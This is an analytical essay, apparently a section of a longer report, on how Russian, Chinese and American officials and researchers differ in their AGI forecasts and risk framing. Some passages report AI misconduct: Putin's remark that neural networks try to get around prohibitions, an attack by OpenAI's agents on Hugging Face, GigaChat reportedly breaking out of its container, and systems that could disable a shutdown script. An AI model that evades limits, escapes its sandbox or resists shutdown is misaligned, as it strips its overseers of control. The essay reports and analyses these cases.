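Putin's best-known statement about AI dates from 1 September 2017, when he told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reported it a few days later. In the same talk he said that AI also brought hard-to-predict threats and that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. He predicted that AI would bring power, but he did not say when or describe the AI that would do so. He did not mention superintelligence, so the remark does not show that Russia is racing towards it.

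Putin's later remarks on leadership have mostly been about economics. In 2019 he cited a forecast that the world market for AI products would grow almost 17-fold to about $500 billion by 2024, Russoft reported. In 2026 he told a forum in Kazakhstan that AI had become the most important field for the world economy's future and that states and large companies were competing intensely to lead it, according to Samaa TV's *Putin sees AI as key battleground for global economic leadership*.

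Putin speaks about AI each year at AI Journey, a conference that Sber runs in Moscow. Sber sells AI and uses the conference to show him its products. In 2024, for example, he toured an exhibition of generative AI with Sber's head, German Gref, before speaking, according to President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). A speech to that audience is likely to favour investment and adoption.

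Putin's main theme in his statements on AI is technological sovereignty, the ability to keep using and developing AI without another country's permission. In 2023 he said that monopolistic dominance of foreign AI in Russia was unacceptable and promised more supercomputers and better education, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly*. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that in 2025 he called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian generative models. He also wanted to use the country's growing nuclear industry to power AI computing, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*.

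In November 2026 he described the fear behind this policy, saying that Russia must not again end up in a situation where others "press a button" and everything stops working, Vedomosti reported. Many foreign technology companies left Russia or cut off services after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so Russian officials are more familiar with this danger than with loss of control over AI.

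### Foreign models and foreign values

A second fear is that foreign models will keep working and change what Russians think. Putin complained in 2023 that some Western search systems and models ignored or "cancelled" Russian language and culture, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). Two years later he said language models could influence the views of entire nations, Bryanski reported. In November 2026 he again argued that AI must be sovereign because models trained on foreign values are dangerous, according to Infox.

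The two fears have different remedies. A Russian company can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch it off, but the model will still reflect its Chinese developers' data and choices. Only a model that Russians have trained, or at least heavily retrained, addresses both fears.

The concern about values has a factual basis, since developers do choose how their models answer questions about politics and history. The concern also suits a government that already controls much of the media. Chinese officials have a similar worry. Neither of Putin's two fears requires AI to become more intelligent than people, and he could hold both whether he expected general AI in 2030, in 2100 or never.

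### Putin on danger from AI itself

Putin has taken several positions on whether AI itself could be dangerous. At AI Journey in 2020, a virtual assistant asked him whether AI could become president. He said he hoped not, at least for now, and that AI had no heart, soul, compassion or conscience. Smolin and Shen write that many scientists who doubt machines can replace people hold similar beliefs.

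In an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024, Putin said that nobody could stop AI research, just as nobody could have stopped the use of gunpowder. But he expected countries to reach an international agreement once they realised that uncontrolled development of AI was a threat, and compared this with how nuclear powers began to negotiate about their weapons. This leaves open whether they would recognise the threat in time, which is the main worry of people who expect an intelligence explosion.

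In October 2026 he warned the Valdai Discussion Club, a yearly gathering of foreign-policy specialists, about "digital totalitarianism". He repeated some experts' concern that people could tune algorithms to their own interests and use them to make everyone think alike, and said the result would be as grim and inhuman as the totalitarian societies of the past, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. The danger he described comes from the people who own the AI. Critics of the Kremlin could describe its own control of the internet the same way.

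While discussing the consequences of technical progress, including in war, he then said there was already a recorded case of AI making a decision by itself. At the same meeting, according to RT, he said the world needed to work out rules in good time for using AI.

In his speech at AI Journey on 26 November, he gave his most detailed account of what AI can now do. AI had reached "a qualitatively different level of autonomy", RIA Novosti reported him as saying. He said that models that only answered questions a couple of years ago had become the brains of agents that plan their work, use other devices, and check and correct their own mistakes. According to Vesti, he added that agents were already displacing junior staff and could in time replace mid-level staff, which is the closest he came to a forecast, though he gave no date.

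In the same speech, according to Вести's paraphrase, Putin said that neural networks were becoming smarter and more cunning and were even trying to get around certain prohibitions. He seems to accept that some AI systems resist the limits people set. His description is close to what TC260, the Chinese standards committee, had written about current models in September. Ten days before the speech, Qing Yuan had also suggested in the Chinese journal Qiushi that such systems might threaten human survival, but Putin did not suggest this.

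### Rules for AI agents

Putin's main remedy is to define which steps an AI agent may not take without human control and participation. He justified this largely on commercial grounds. Kommersant reported him as saying that agents already sign contracts and make payments, and are forming an "agent economy". He also proposed liability insurance for developers of AI systems and the services that use them. Digital platforms, banks, business associations and Russia's AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Sber and Yandex, are to agree on the rules and propose them to the government.

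Insurance can work well when an AI agent orders the wrong goods, because insurers can estimate how often this happens and charge careless companies more. It works badly for rare disasters, because insurers have no past claims to set prices from and the damage could exceed what they could pay. A list of forbidden steps works only to the extent that it can be enforced, which is harder if, as Putin said, models try to get around prohibitions. Companies that write their own rules have an incentive to keep them lenient.

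Putin also wants light rules. He called for protecting citizens and infrastructure from AI threats but warned against excessive bans, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper. Russian law has mostly followed this approach since 2020, when the government began letting companies test AI under temporary exemptions from ordinary rules. A 2024 amendment required companies in these experiments to insure themselves against harm caused by AI, so his November proposal would extend an existing idea.

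The most direct Russian text on loss of control is the AI Code of Ethics, which the AI Alliance and leading Russian companies and institutes signed in October 2021. The code has no legal force and applies only to civilian systems. One clause, headed "control of recursive self-improvement", encourages developers to cooperate in finding and checking information about ways of creating strong AI, and in preventing the threats it may pose. Under the same clause, the state should control the use of strong AI.

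The code's clause on AI that improves itself predates the first version of TC260's framework by almost three years, so its drafters knew of the idea well before it became popular. But the code sets no tests, no threshold for state intervention and no penalty, so a company could sign it without changing anything it does. The drafters considered the danger worth including, but the clause gives little indication of how likely they thought it was.

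### What the military expects

In a 2013 article, Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, wrote that fully robotic units able to fight on their own might soon exist. Analysts at CNA, an American defence research organisation, found in 2021 that Russian military writers mainly wanted AI to process information faster, help commanders decide and make drones and other robots more independent. In 2022 the Defence Ministry set up an AI department and adopted a policy on AI weapons.

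Military enthusiasm for autonomy is poor evidence of a short AGI timeline, because autonomous weapons do not require general AI. A drone that recognises a tank after losing its radio link needs good image recognition and a small computer, and the war in Ukraine has given both sides an urgent reason to build such drones.

It does affect how Russia talks about control. The UN General Assembly has voted repeatedly on resolutions about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The resolutions asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, arranged consultations or urged countries to move towards an agreement, but none banned anything. Russia voted against all three resolutions below.

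| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee (disarmament), November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

In 2025 the United States also voted against, so Russia was no longer the only leading military power to do so.

Russian diplomats have given several reasons for their opposition to a binding treaty:

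- Existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, so no new treaty or moratorium is needed.
- Countries have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Russia's own definition covers only unmanned systems, other than munitions, that carry out missions without any involvement of an operator.
- Autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators and so reduce harm to civilians.
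- People can keep control by limiting a weapon's targets, area and operating time and by keeping the ability to switch it off. How to do this should be left to each state.
- The right forum is the group of experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a parallel process in the General Assembly would undermine it.

The argument about definitions has some merit, because a treaty that covered every missile with automatic guidance would be unworkable. But Russia's definition is so narrow that it would exclude most weapons now in use or development, including drones that choose their own targets after a soldier launches them. Russia's preferred forum also works by consensus, so Russia can block any result it dislikes. Russia is using large numbers of drones in a war, so it has reasons to avoid limits on them whatever it thinks of the wider risks of AI.

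The Russian diplomats' claim most relevant to general AI is that people can keep control of a weapon by limiting it and switching it off. This is reasonable for a drone with a short battery life, which is the kind of machine they were discussing, but it would not hold for a system that could copy itself or disable its shutdown script. Their confidence therefore doesn't show what they think about such systems.

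### Reactions to the incidents of 2026

Russian officials treated the events of summer and autumn 2026 mainly as a cybersecurity problem. Putin said in November that the number of incidents involving AI had multiplied around the world. Вести reported him as saying that specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a sharp rise in cyberattacks that used AI. He said AI could greatly amplify people's mistakes and malicious acts as well as their abilities, and that its access to data, systems and resources could create further threats. He wanted better protection for the state, critical infrastructure, businesses and citizens.

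Most of this describes people misusing a tool, unlike the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The point about access to systems and resources could also apply to that attack, and the remark about cunning models fits it better than it fits ordinary crime.

Others in Russia reacted very differently. Anton Frolov of Sber said the fear that AI is escaping control is just American publicity. On the day of Putin's speech, RBC reported that Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, saw the development of AI as a sign that the apocalypse is approaching. His alarm is religious, so it is weak evidence of what engineers or ministers expect, but it does suggest that talking publicly about an AI catastrophe is not taboo in Russia, at least for someone of his rank.

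### Why officials say so little about loss of control

One possible explanation is that Russian officials don't believe in the danger. Frolov's remarks and Putin's 2020 comment about machines lacking a soul support this. But complete disbelief is hard to reconcile with other official statements. The 2019 strategy warned of negative consequences from strong AI, the ethics code has its clause on self-improvement, and Putin has described uncontrolled development as a threat that may one day require a treaty.

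The evidence fits better with Russian officials treating the danger as a low priority. When they mention it, they give it a sentence or a clause before returning to adoption, independence and cyberattacks, for which they set targets, form committees and allocate money. Russia is at war and under sanctions, so it has more immediate problems. The strategy's target of 80% public trust also gives ministries a reason not to publicise frightening scenarios.

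Russia's lack of leading models probably contributes. Gref and Yandex's Alexander Kraynov admit that the country is behind, and officials may expect loss of control to happen first in American or Chinese laboratories. Eric Xu of Huawei made a similar point about China. Frolov's account of GigaChat breaking out of its container is a partial counterexample, because his company has seen the behaviour and still treats it as an ordinary defect.

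Putin has asked for international rules on AI, but he does not appear to have called for a slowdown, even though Russia is behind and could benefit from persuading the leading countries to slow down. Warning them about the risks would take little effort. He may think that a pause would keep Russia behind, or that nobody would keep to it. He may also not think the danger is close.

We cannot tell from the documents which explanation matters most. A plan for spreading AI through the economy would probably omit human extinction even if its drafters feared it, and a speech at a Sber conference is an unlikely place to raise it. Any serious assessment by the Security Council or the intelligence services would be secret. Spending would be more informative than public statements. If the strategy to 2036 funded research on controlling advanced AI, or required AI systems to be tested for deception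 before release, that would be good evidence that officials take the danger seriously. If it did neither, it would seem more likely that officials consider the danger a low priority, though they might simply not believe in it.

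## Do the differences come from information, incentives or framing?

Chinese, Russian and English-language forecasts differ on the timing, path and dangers of AI progress. The Russian entries in this table are tentative because they draw on a few speakers and documents.

| Subject | What differs |
|---|---|
| Dates | In conference surveys, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those educated in North America. In public, though, heads of American AI companies often name a year for AGI, while their Chinese and Russian counterparts seldom do. |
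| Path | Leading American companies mostly expect to get there by automating programming and then AI research. Chinese scientists more often want robots, brain-like networks or built-in values as well, and some Russians want explicit logic. |
| Danger | Researchers educated in Asia rated extinction at least as likely as others did. But Chinese officials write more about misuse and political stability than about losing control of AI, and Russian officials more about dependence on foreign technology. |

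If information explains these differences, people disagree because they have seen different things. Their views should converge once they all see the same results, and people who work with the strongest systems should differ from everyone else, whatever their nationality. If incentives explain them, people say what benefits them or keeps them safe. Their statements should then vary with their job and audience, and people with similar jobs in different countries should say similar things. If framing explains them, changing only the wording or translation of a question should change the forecasts.

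All three explanations can be partly true, and some evidence fits more than one. For example, a founder who starts talking about self-improving AI after an American breakthrough may have learned something from it, or may be saying what investors now want to hear.

### American forecasts reach China quickly

Chinese experts can easily find out what American experts think. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) reported that several Chinese outlets promptly translate and analyse interviews with prominent figures such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In September 2026, Chinese state media relayed the Anthropic researchers' warning about the destruction of humanity, two days after the American news site Axios reported it, as Cowhig's translation shows.

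Many technical readers in China read Western sources without waiting for a translation. A large Chinese online community that shares AI resources as a "way to AGI" relies overwhelmingly on Western sources, especially from Silicon Valley, according to ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*. *Topology of "China AI"* describes an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies who starts his day by reading X and debating on LessWrong, an English-language forum where people have long argued about the dangers of AI. He isn't typical, but people like him can bring American arguments into Chinese companies within hours.

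Much less information flows from China to English-speaking readers than the other way. Bit Wise observed that these readers seldom engage with what Chinese public intellectuals think about governing AI. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from foreigners not knowing Chinese views.

### How Chinese media covered *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* is a good test because it combines early dates and a warning of catastrophe with a politically awkward story about China. In it, Chinese spies steal an American model, and a Chinese AI betrays its makers in secret talks with an American AI.

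In April 2025 anyone in China could open the scenario's website without special software. The technology outlet 新智元 published an article on the scenario within a day of its release, and two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper (澎湃新闻), also carried it. According to the article, AGI would arrive in July 2027, and by December people would have only a few months left to control their own future. The article also said that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70%. But its timeline left out everything about China, including the race with the United States.

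Coverage elsewhere over the next few days mostly followed the same pattern. Two bloggers got around the problem, one by calling China "East Big" (东大) and the other by labelling the scenario science fiction before covering model theft and even Taiwan. The second post had only 24 views two weeks later. A subtitled video of an interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander ended before the parts about China and about AI with the wrong goals. That may not have been censorship, since the uploader could have just stopped translating after the first 46 minutes of the three-hour recording.

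It is unclear whether the author, an editor or an official removed the references to China from the mainstream article. Either way, Chinese readers could still read about the forecast dates and the danger, but not about the rivalry. This kind of censorship is therefore a poor explanation for a Chinese expert giving a later date for AGI, but a better one for why few people in China publicly discuss a race, or what a powerful Chinese AI might do to the Party.

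People who had access to the same scenario still disagreed about it. A discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew more than 155,000 views. One user took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo had been right before. Others called it semi-science fiction or suspected that it was meant to influence American policy, and many resented China's role as the villain. This evidence comes from only nine articles, videos and discussions from a few days in 2025, most with small audiences, but it doesn't suggest that Chinese sceptics doubted the scenario for lack of information.

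### What a lag of a few months can explain

The best public Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. A lag that short can't explain forecasts that differ by decades. Someone who learned everything half a year late should hold roughly the forecasts that well-informed Americans held half a year ago. The AI Futures Project moved one of its main forecast dates by more than a year in early 2026, so a lag might produce a gap of a year or two among people who revise their forecasts that quickly.

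Unreleased models could widen the real difference in information. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. Outsiders would then lack the most relevant evidence, but the divide would be between a few hundred or thousand company insiders and everyone else, including professors at Stanford, rather than between Americans and Chinese.

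People within China also have different information. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China's leaders seemed surprised by DeepSeek's success in early 2025. If they were, they knew less about Chinese AI than many Chinese engineers did.

### Signs that views are converging

Views about the path have moved closer together in the past year. In June 2026, when Anthropic said its Mythos model was getting closer to recursive self-improvement, Chow reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu has since set aside most of its new funding for self-improvement, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

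Official language about danger has changed too. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a low priority while those models lagged, and thought regulating applications was enough. As Chinese models approached the frontier, Xi Jinping gave AI risks a more prominent place in his speeches. This fits the information explanation, but Lu also sees an incentive, because a country that wants to lead global AI governance has to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns.

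People who see the same evidence may also take time to agree. Suppose an American investor thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and a Chinese official thinks there is a 10% chance. Both see a result that they consider four times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. By the rules of probability, the investor should move to 80% and the official to about 31%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 49, even though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence. After three independent results of this strength, they would be at about 98% and 88%, a gap of around 11 points.

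Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes a similar difference in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026). He says Americans fit every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem into a story about whether AGI is close, while China's political leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. The investor and the official in the example differ only in their starting point. If Sheehan is right, Chinese leaders may also see each result as weaker evidence for AGI, so the two sides' views would converge even more slowly.

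### What Chinese speakers have to gain or lose

The interviews by Field and colleagues show how much employers matter. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss such scenarios. One participant said people in universities feared losing funding if they raised the subject, and another said they risked looking like crackpots. Most participants worked in the West, so nationality can't explain the split.

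The study contains much less about China. Field and colleagues list only one participant from a Chinese university, a professor who said that people on the social network Weibo did not think an intelligence explosion was possible. The professor, by contrast, thought AI companies would eventually try to remove humans from AI research "by all means", but called Chinese AI companies "very application oriented" and said they just wanted to make money. Weibo users are not a sample of experts, and the study's group of leading companies consisted of five American-owned firms. The interviews took place almost a year before Zhipu announced its plan for self-training models. Field and colleagues describe the international comparison as speculative.

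Investors give Chinese and American founders different incentives to talk about AGI. In early 2025 Liang Wenfeng was complaining that Chinese venture capitalists wanted quick returns, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate about China's AGI ambitions. A founder who needs their money is better off talking about products, while an American founder who has to raise tens of billions of dollars needs a story about something bigger.

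If incentives explain the differences, Chinese companies with businesses like those of the American giants should talk about AGI as they do. Alibaba, which sells computing power, does. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors and the public in 2025 that AGI was its ultimate goal. He reasoned that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, a machine with most human abilities would create the largest industry in the world. Huawei sells AI hardware, but its founder, Ren Zhengfei, says that China's focus is on using AI for practical problems. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports Ren's view alongside those of several scientists who do name AGI as their goal.

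Public money can affect which words people use by giving ordinary software companies a reason to call their products "general AI". *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes a 2023 "general AI" competition in Anhui province that involved more than 300 project teams. Winners could receive financing, and some could get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up their projects locally.

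By contrast, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published work in 2025 on a system that fed records of its own activity back into training and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian notes that many Americans would call this recursive self-improvement, but the institute described it in terms of agents and the government's targets for AI adoption. She doubts that such laboratories are hiding anything. Automating programming and research is useful regardless of one's views on AGI, and Chinese researchers have little reason to use the American term.

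A leaked transcript allows a rare comparison between what a Chinese founder says in public and in private. Thompson reports that the transcript, from a closed investor meeting in May 2026, showed that Liang was set on building AGI. Liang had said much the same in public in 2024. He may have tailored his remarks to investors, so the transcript doesn't reveal what he privately believes, but it gives no sign that he tells them something different from what he tells the public.

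### The suspicion that warnings serve the leader

Song-Chun Zhu's complaint about an American "narrative" is an argument about incentives. In the interview that CSET translated, he says American companies present data, computing power and chips as barriers that nobody else can overcome. He argues that people elsewhere then lose confidence and invest less, capital flows to the United States, and the American lead grows. On this account, the forecast that huge computing clusters will produce general AI is partly self-fulfilling.

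The mechanism is plausible, and it could apply to Zhu too. He runs an institute that the Beijing government and the science ministry set up to pursue a different route to general AI. If everyone accepted that computing power was decisive, his institute would have a weaker claim to public money. Anton Kolonin's preference for efficient AI in Russia is open to the same doubt.

Qian applies this idea to both countries. China has fewer advanced chips but a strong robotics industry, and many of its scientists expect general AI to need experience of the physical world. The United States has plenty of chips and less manufacturing, and its companies expect software to improve itself. In each case, the theory suits the country's existing strengths. But Zhipu has bet on self-improvement despite being short of chips, and Google DeepMind, which has plenty, also builds world models, which predict how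 an environment will respond to an action. A shortage may influence which ideas spread without determining what any one researcher believes.

### American laboratories have incentives too

American AI companies gain from short timelines. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and manage investors' expectations.

The companies can also gain from the idea of a race. OpenAI has told the US government that China is determined to overtake America by 2030, according to ChinaTalk. A government that believes this is more likely to approve power stations and data centres and less likely to impose strict rules. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a race powerful but misleading, and argues that American companies are the ones racing.

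Predicting catastrophe may make a company look responsible and its product look powerful, but it also invites regulation and lawsuits. Critics in Beijing saw Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to protect a lead. But a slowdown could also have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, so his financial interest was not clear-cut.

Former employees offer a partial test, because they know what insiders knew at the time but no longer draw a salary from the company. In the interviews, current company researchers mostly saw a clear path, while former employees had mixed views. This suggests that pay or workplace culture matters. But only four former employees were interviewed, and people who doubt a company's plans are more likely to leave it.

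Incentives alone don't explain the early American forecasts. The AI Futures Project sells no AI models, yet its forecasts are about as early as those of the company heads. It does benefit from attention, and alarming forecasts attract more of it. Company researchers also have a reason besides incentives to expect fast progress. One told Field and colleagues that people inside the laboratories had watched years of sceptical arguments prove false. This experience is both information and part of the laboratories' culture, and the interviews can't separate the effects of the two.

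### How translation changes a forecast

Four terms cause most of the trouble when forecasts cross languages.

| Term | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | General-purpose AI: software that can do many kinds of task | AGI: a machine that matches people |
| 安全 | Safety: preventing accidents and loss of control | Security: protecting the state, its networks and public order |
| 智能爆发 | Intelligence explosion: AI that improves itself faster and faster | A burst of intelligence: any sudden surge in ability |
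| безопасность | Safety: the system does no harm | Security: nobody can attack or misuse the system |

#### General-purpose AI or AGI

CSET's translator prefers to translate 通用人工智能 as "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system rather than one that resembles human thought. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang put the term first among the misconceptions they discuss in CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence*.

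Translation can change what a Chinese source seems to forecast. ChinaTalk reports that People's Daily wrote in 2023 that 通用人工智能 was still in its "early stages". If the term is translated as "general-purpose AI", the sentence describes ChatGPT and its rivals as a young technology. If it is translated as "AGI", the sentence sounds like a forecast, and some readers would conclude that human-level AI had begun to appear, while others would conclude that it was far away. The context favours "general-purpose AI", because the article was explaining the difference between specialised AI and AI that can do several tasks.

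The context can also favour translating 通用人工智能 as "AGI". China's five-year plan of March 2026 calls for exploring ways to develop 通用人工智能 and separately promotes "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型). Qian argues that the planners must therefore mean something beyond today's models by the first term. She is probably right, but such a system need not be human-level, and a call to explore ways to develop it does not set a date.

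Even when two people agree on the translation, they may disagree about what AGI includes. Zhang Ya-Qin's forecast date for AGI, for example, is years later if AGI must also act in the physical world. Comparing that later date with an American forecast for AI that can do office work would suggest a disagreement that may not exist.

#### Safety, security and control

The Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024 published them in Chinese and English. The English version uses "safety and security" where the Chinese uses 安全. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the commitments as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agreed on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project disagrees, pointing to a standard from China's internet regulator that ten of the seventeen signatories helped draft. The standard lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist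 values" at the top, and requires companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions.

The same company may be required to test for political errors and also choose to test for dangerous abilities. But anyone who counts Chinese statements about 安全 ("safety" or "security") as statements about losing control of AI will greatly overestimate how many people worry about that.

The Russian word безопасность is just as broad. Russians use it for the UN Security Council (Совет Безопасности) and for workplace safety rules (техника безопасности), so безопасность ИИ can mean protecting people from an AI or protecting a bank's AI from hackers. This may be partly why the HSE foresight exercise put alignment and defence against hacking under one heading, although English-speaking researchers sometimes group them too.

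Translation can also leave out a warning. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that Xi's July 2026 speech contained his first known mention of 失控, "loss of control", as a risk specific to AI. The English passage on risk in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* includes "misuse and abuse" and a call for human control, but not that phrase, so someone who read only this passage would miss what Arcesati considered new.

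#### Explosion or burst

In the November Qiushi article, 智能爆发 could mean an intelligence explosion, which would make it a forecast about the path to superintelligence, or a burst, which could refer to one large jump that then levels off. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers took the phrase in the looser sense, and Sheehan calls the article's warning about human survival the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

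#### The American "super intelligence"

English terms are no more reliable. In September 2026 the American summary of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi used "super intelligence" where earlier documents would have used "artificial intelligence". People's Daily Online's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American choice of term. Three days later Trump ordered federal agencies to make the same change in their documents and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

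A Chinese analyst who reads that American agencies already use "super intelligence" to process tax forms could reasonably wonder whether the US government has built something new. The technology would be the same as it was in August. Only the wording changed, so the analyst's confusion would come from framing alone.

### Whether China's leaders expect AGI soon

Analysts who study the same Chinese documents disagree about whether the leadership believes in near-term AGI. The dispute involves information, incentives and framing, because what the leaders know is secret, their statements serve several purposes and the key term is ambiguous.

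#### The case that they do

Johnson makes the fullest argument that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI. He starts with the State Council's 2017 plan, which included research on "general" AI models and theory, and a 2018 Politburo session where Xi told scientists to enter AI's uncharted territory. Beijing's city government backed Zhu's institute in 2020 and published measures for "exploring new paths" to AGI in 2023. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Shanghai launched its own AGI programme and Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. Johnson argues that spreading AI through the economy supports the pursuit of AGI rather than replacing it, because using AI in factories and hospitals brings money and political support for advanced research.

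Other evidence supports this. In spring 2023 the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能 (general AI). Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed it in April 2025, thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive, act and adapt in the physical and social world, Qian reports. So the leaders have heard about general AI from someone who takes it seriously. Since then, the five-year plan has listed general AI separately from large models, and the Party's main journal has warned about threats to human survival.

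Johnson's argument is weakest where it infers that officials expect AGI soon because they want it. He shows that they have made general AI a research goal, but governments also fund research on fusion power without expecting it soon. Some of his evidence also depends on translation. He treats an industry ministry meeting about "general large models" as a sign that AGI had become part of industrial strategy, but those words normally refer to products like ChatGPT. He also cites the head of Alibaba as evidence of what the Party-state thinks.

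#### The case that they do not

The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate argues that officials did not act with urgency after the Politburo's 2023 statement. The industry ministry listed 通用人工智能 as a priority alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces, and its projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 advanced chips, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000. China added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024, but they were scattered across many small sites. Regulators also made Baidu wait months before releasing its chatbot to the public.

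The believer in the debate replies that American export controls kept China from building bigger clusters. This is the best objection to the sceptic's case. The sceptic answers that a government convinced AGI was near would at least have pooled the chips it had. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic the winner, but warned that the debate reflected the situation in early 2025.

Later observers have mostly agreed. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, adoption and robots than about AGI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contains the same passage almost word for word, so the two should count as one opinion. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as focused on AI uses they can monitor and steer. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced.

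This case has weaknesses too. It rests mostly on what analysts have not found, and a secret programme would be hard to find. It also relies on spending, which could rise quickly if leaders changed their minds.

#### What the evidence supports

Johnson and the sceptics are partly answering different questions. China's leaders very probably want general AI in some form, as Johnson argues. But there is no good public evidence that the leaders expect it within a few years, as the sceptics argue. The 2026 documents strengthen the first conclusion more than the second.

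ChinaTalk suggested that a sharp concentration of resources and a change in official tone would together be a reason to reconsider. The tone has since changed, but there is little public sign that the state is gathering chips for one large AGI project. If Beijing came to see AGI as a matter of national survival, it would probably also censor foreign forecasts more consistently and give the media a standard line. In September 2026, state media were still reporting American warnings of extinction.

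No comparable debate exists about Russia's leaders. Few analysts seem to suspect that these leaders expect AGI soon, and there is too little public evidence to test the idea.

### Which explanation fits which difference

None of the three explains the gap in survey dates very well. In 2016, the Asian-educated group's HLMI date was 44 years earlier than the North American group's. Missing information and translation are unlikely causes, because conference authors read the same papers and answered the same sets of questions. Incentives may have played a part, since the surveys did not fully account for respondents' employers. Broader optimism about technology and differences in who chose to answer may also have contributed. Dates from different surveys can't simply be compared, because wording changed the answers by more than region did.

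The public silence about when AGI will arrive is easier to explain. Chinese and Russian company heads depend on customers, investors and officials who mostly reward useful products, while American company heads have long raised money on the promise of AGI. Definitions add to the difference, because a scientist who thinks AGI needs a body has a harder time predicting when it will arrive.

Disagreement about the path comes partly from incentives, since researchers favour routes that suit the resources they have. It has also narrowed as AI systems have improved at programming and research, which we would expect if differences in information were another cause.

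Much of the apparent disagreement about danger comes from framing, because 安全 and безопасность cover more than the English word "safety". Limits on speech help explain why Chinese experts say little about a race or dangers to the Party. Experts do disagree about whether to slow down, and their country's position in the race clearly matters there. Beliefs may matter too, since jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to stop near the human level has less reason to fear losing control of it.

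### A survey that could separate them

The best way to separate the explanations would be to ask AI researchers in China, Russia and the United States the same questions, anonymously and in their own languages. The questions should describe a milestone in plain terms, such as doing 90% of office tasks as well as a professional, and a second team should translate them back into the original language to catch errors. The survey could then test each explanation with random assignment:

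1. To test framing, some respondents would see only a label, such as "AGI", 通用人工智能 or сильный ИИ, and others would see only the description. Bilingual respondents would get one of their languages at random.
2. To test information, half would read the same short summary of recent results before answering. If differences in information are the cause, national averages should be closer among those who read it.
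3. To test incentives, half would answer a sensitive question directly and half through a list that hides individual answers.

In the list method, one group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many it agrees with. Another group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My country should slow down its most advanced AI research". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer. If only 20% agree when asked directly, many respondents are hiding their views.

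The survey should also record whether people work for companies, universities or the state, and it should include researchers who have emigrated. Emigrants grew up with the same language and schools as those who stayed, but they have different employers and fewer limits on what they can say. Comparing the two groups would still be imperfect, because the emigrants chose to leave.

Such a survey would need many respondents. Even with 500 people in each list group in a country, and a standard deviation of one statement in their answers, an estimate of 40% could be off by about 12 points either way. The closest attempt so far, a 2020 poll of AI and brain researchers in China, got 49 replies.

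## What the forecasts mean for agreements between governments

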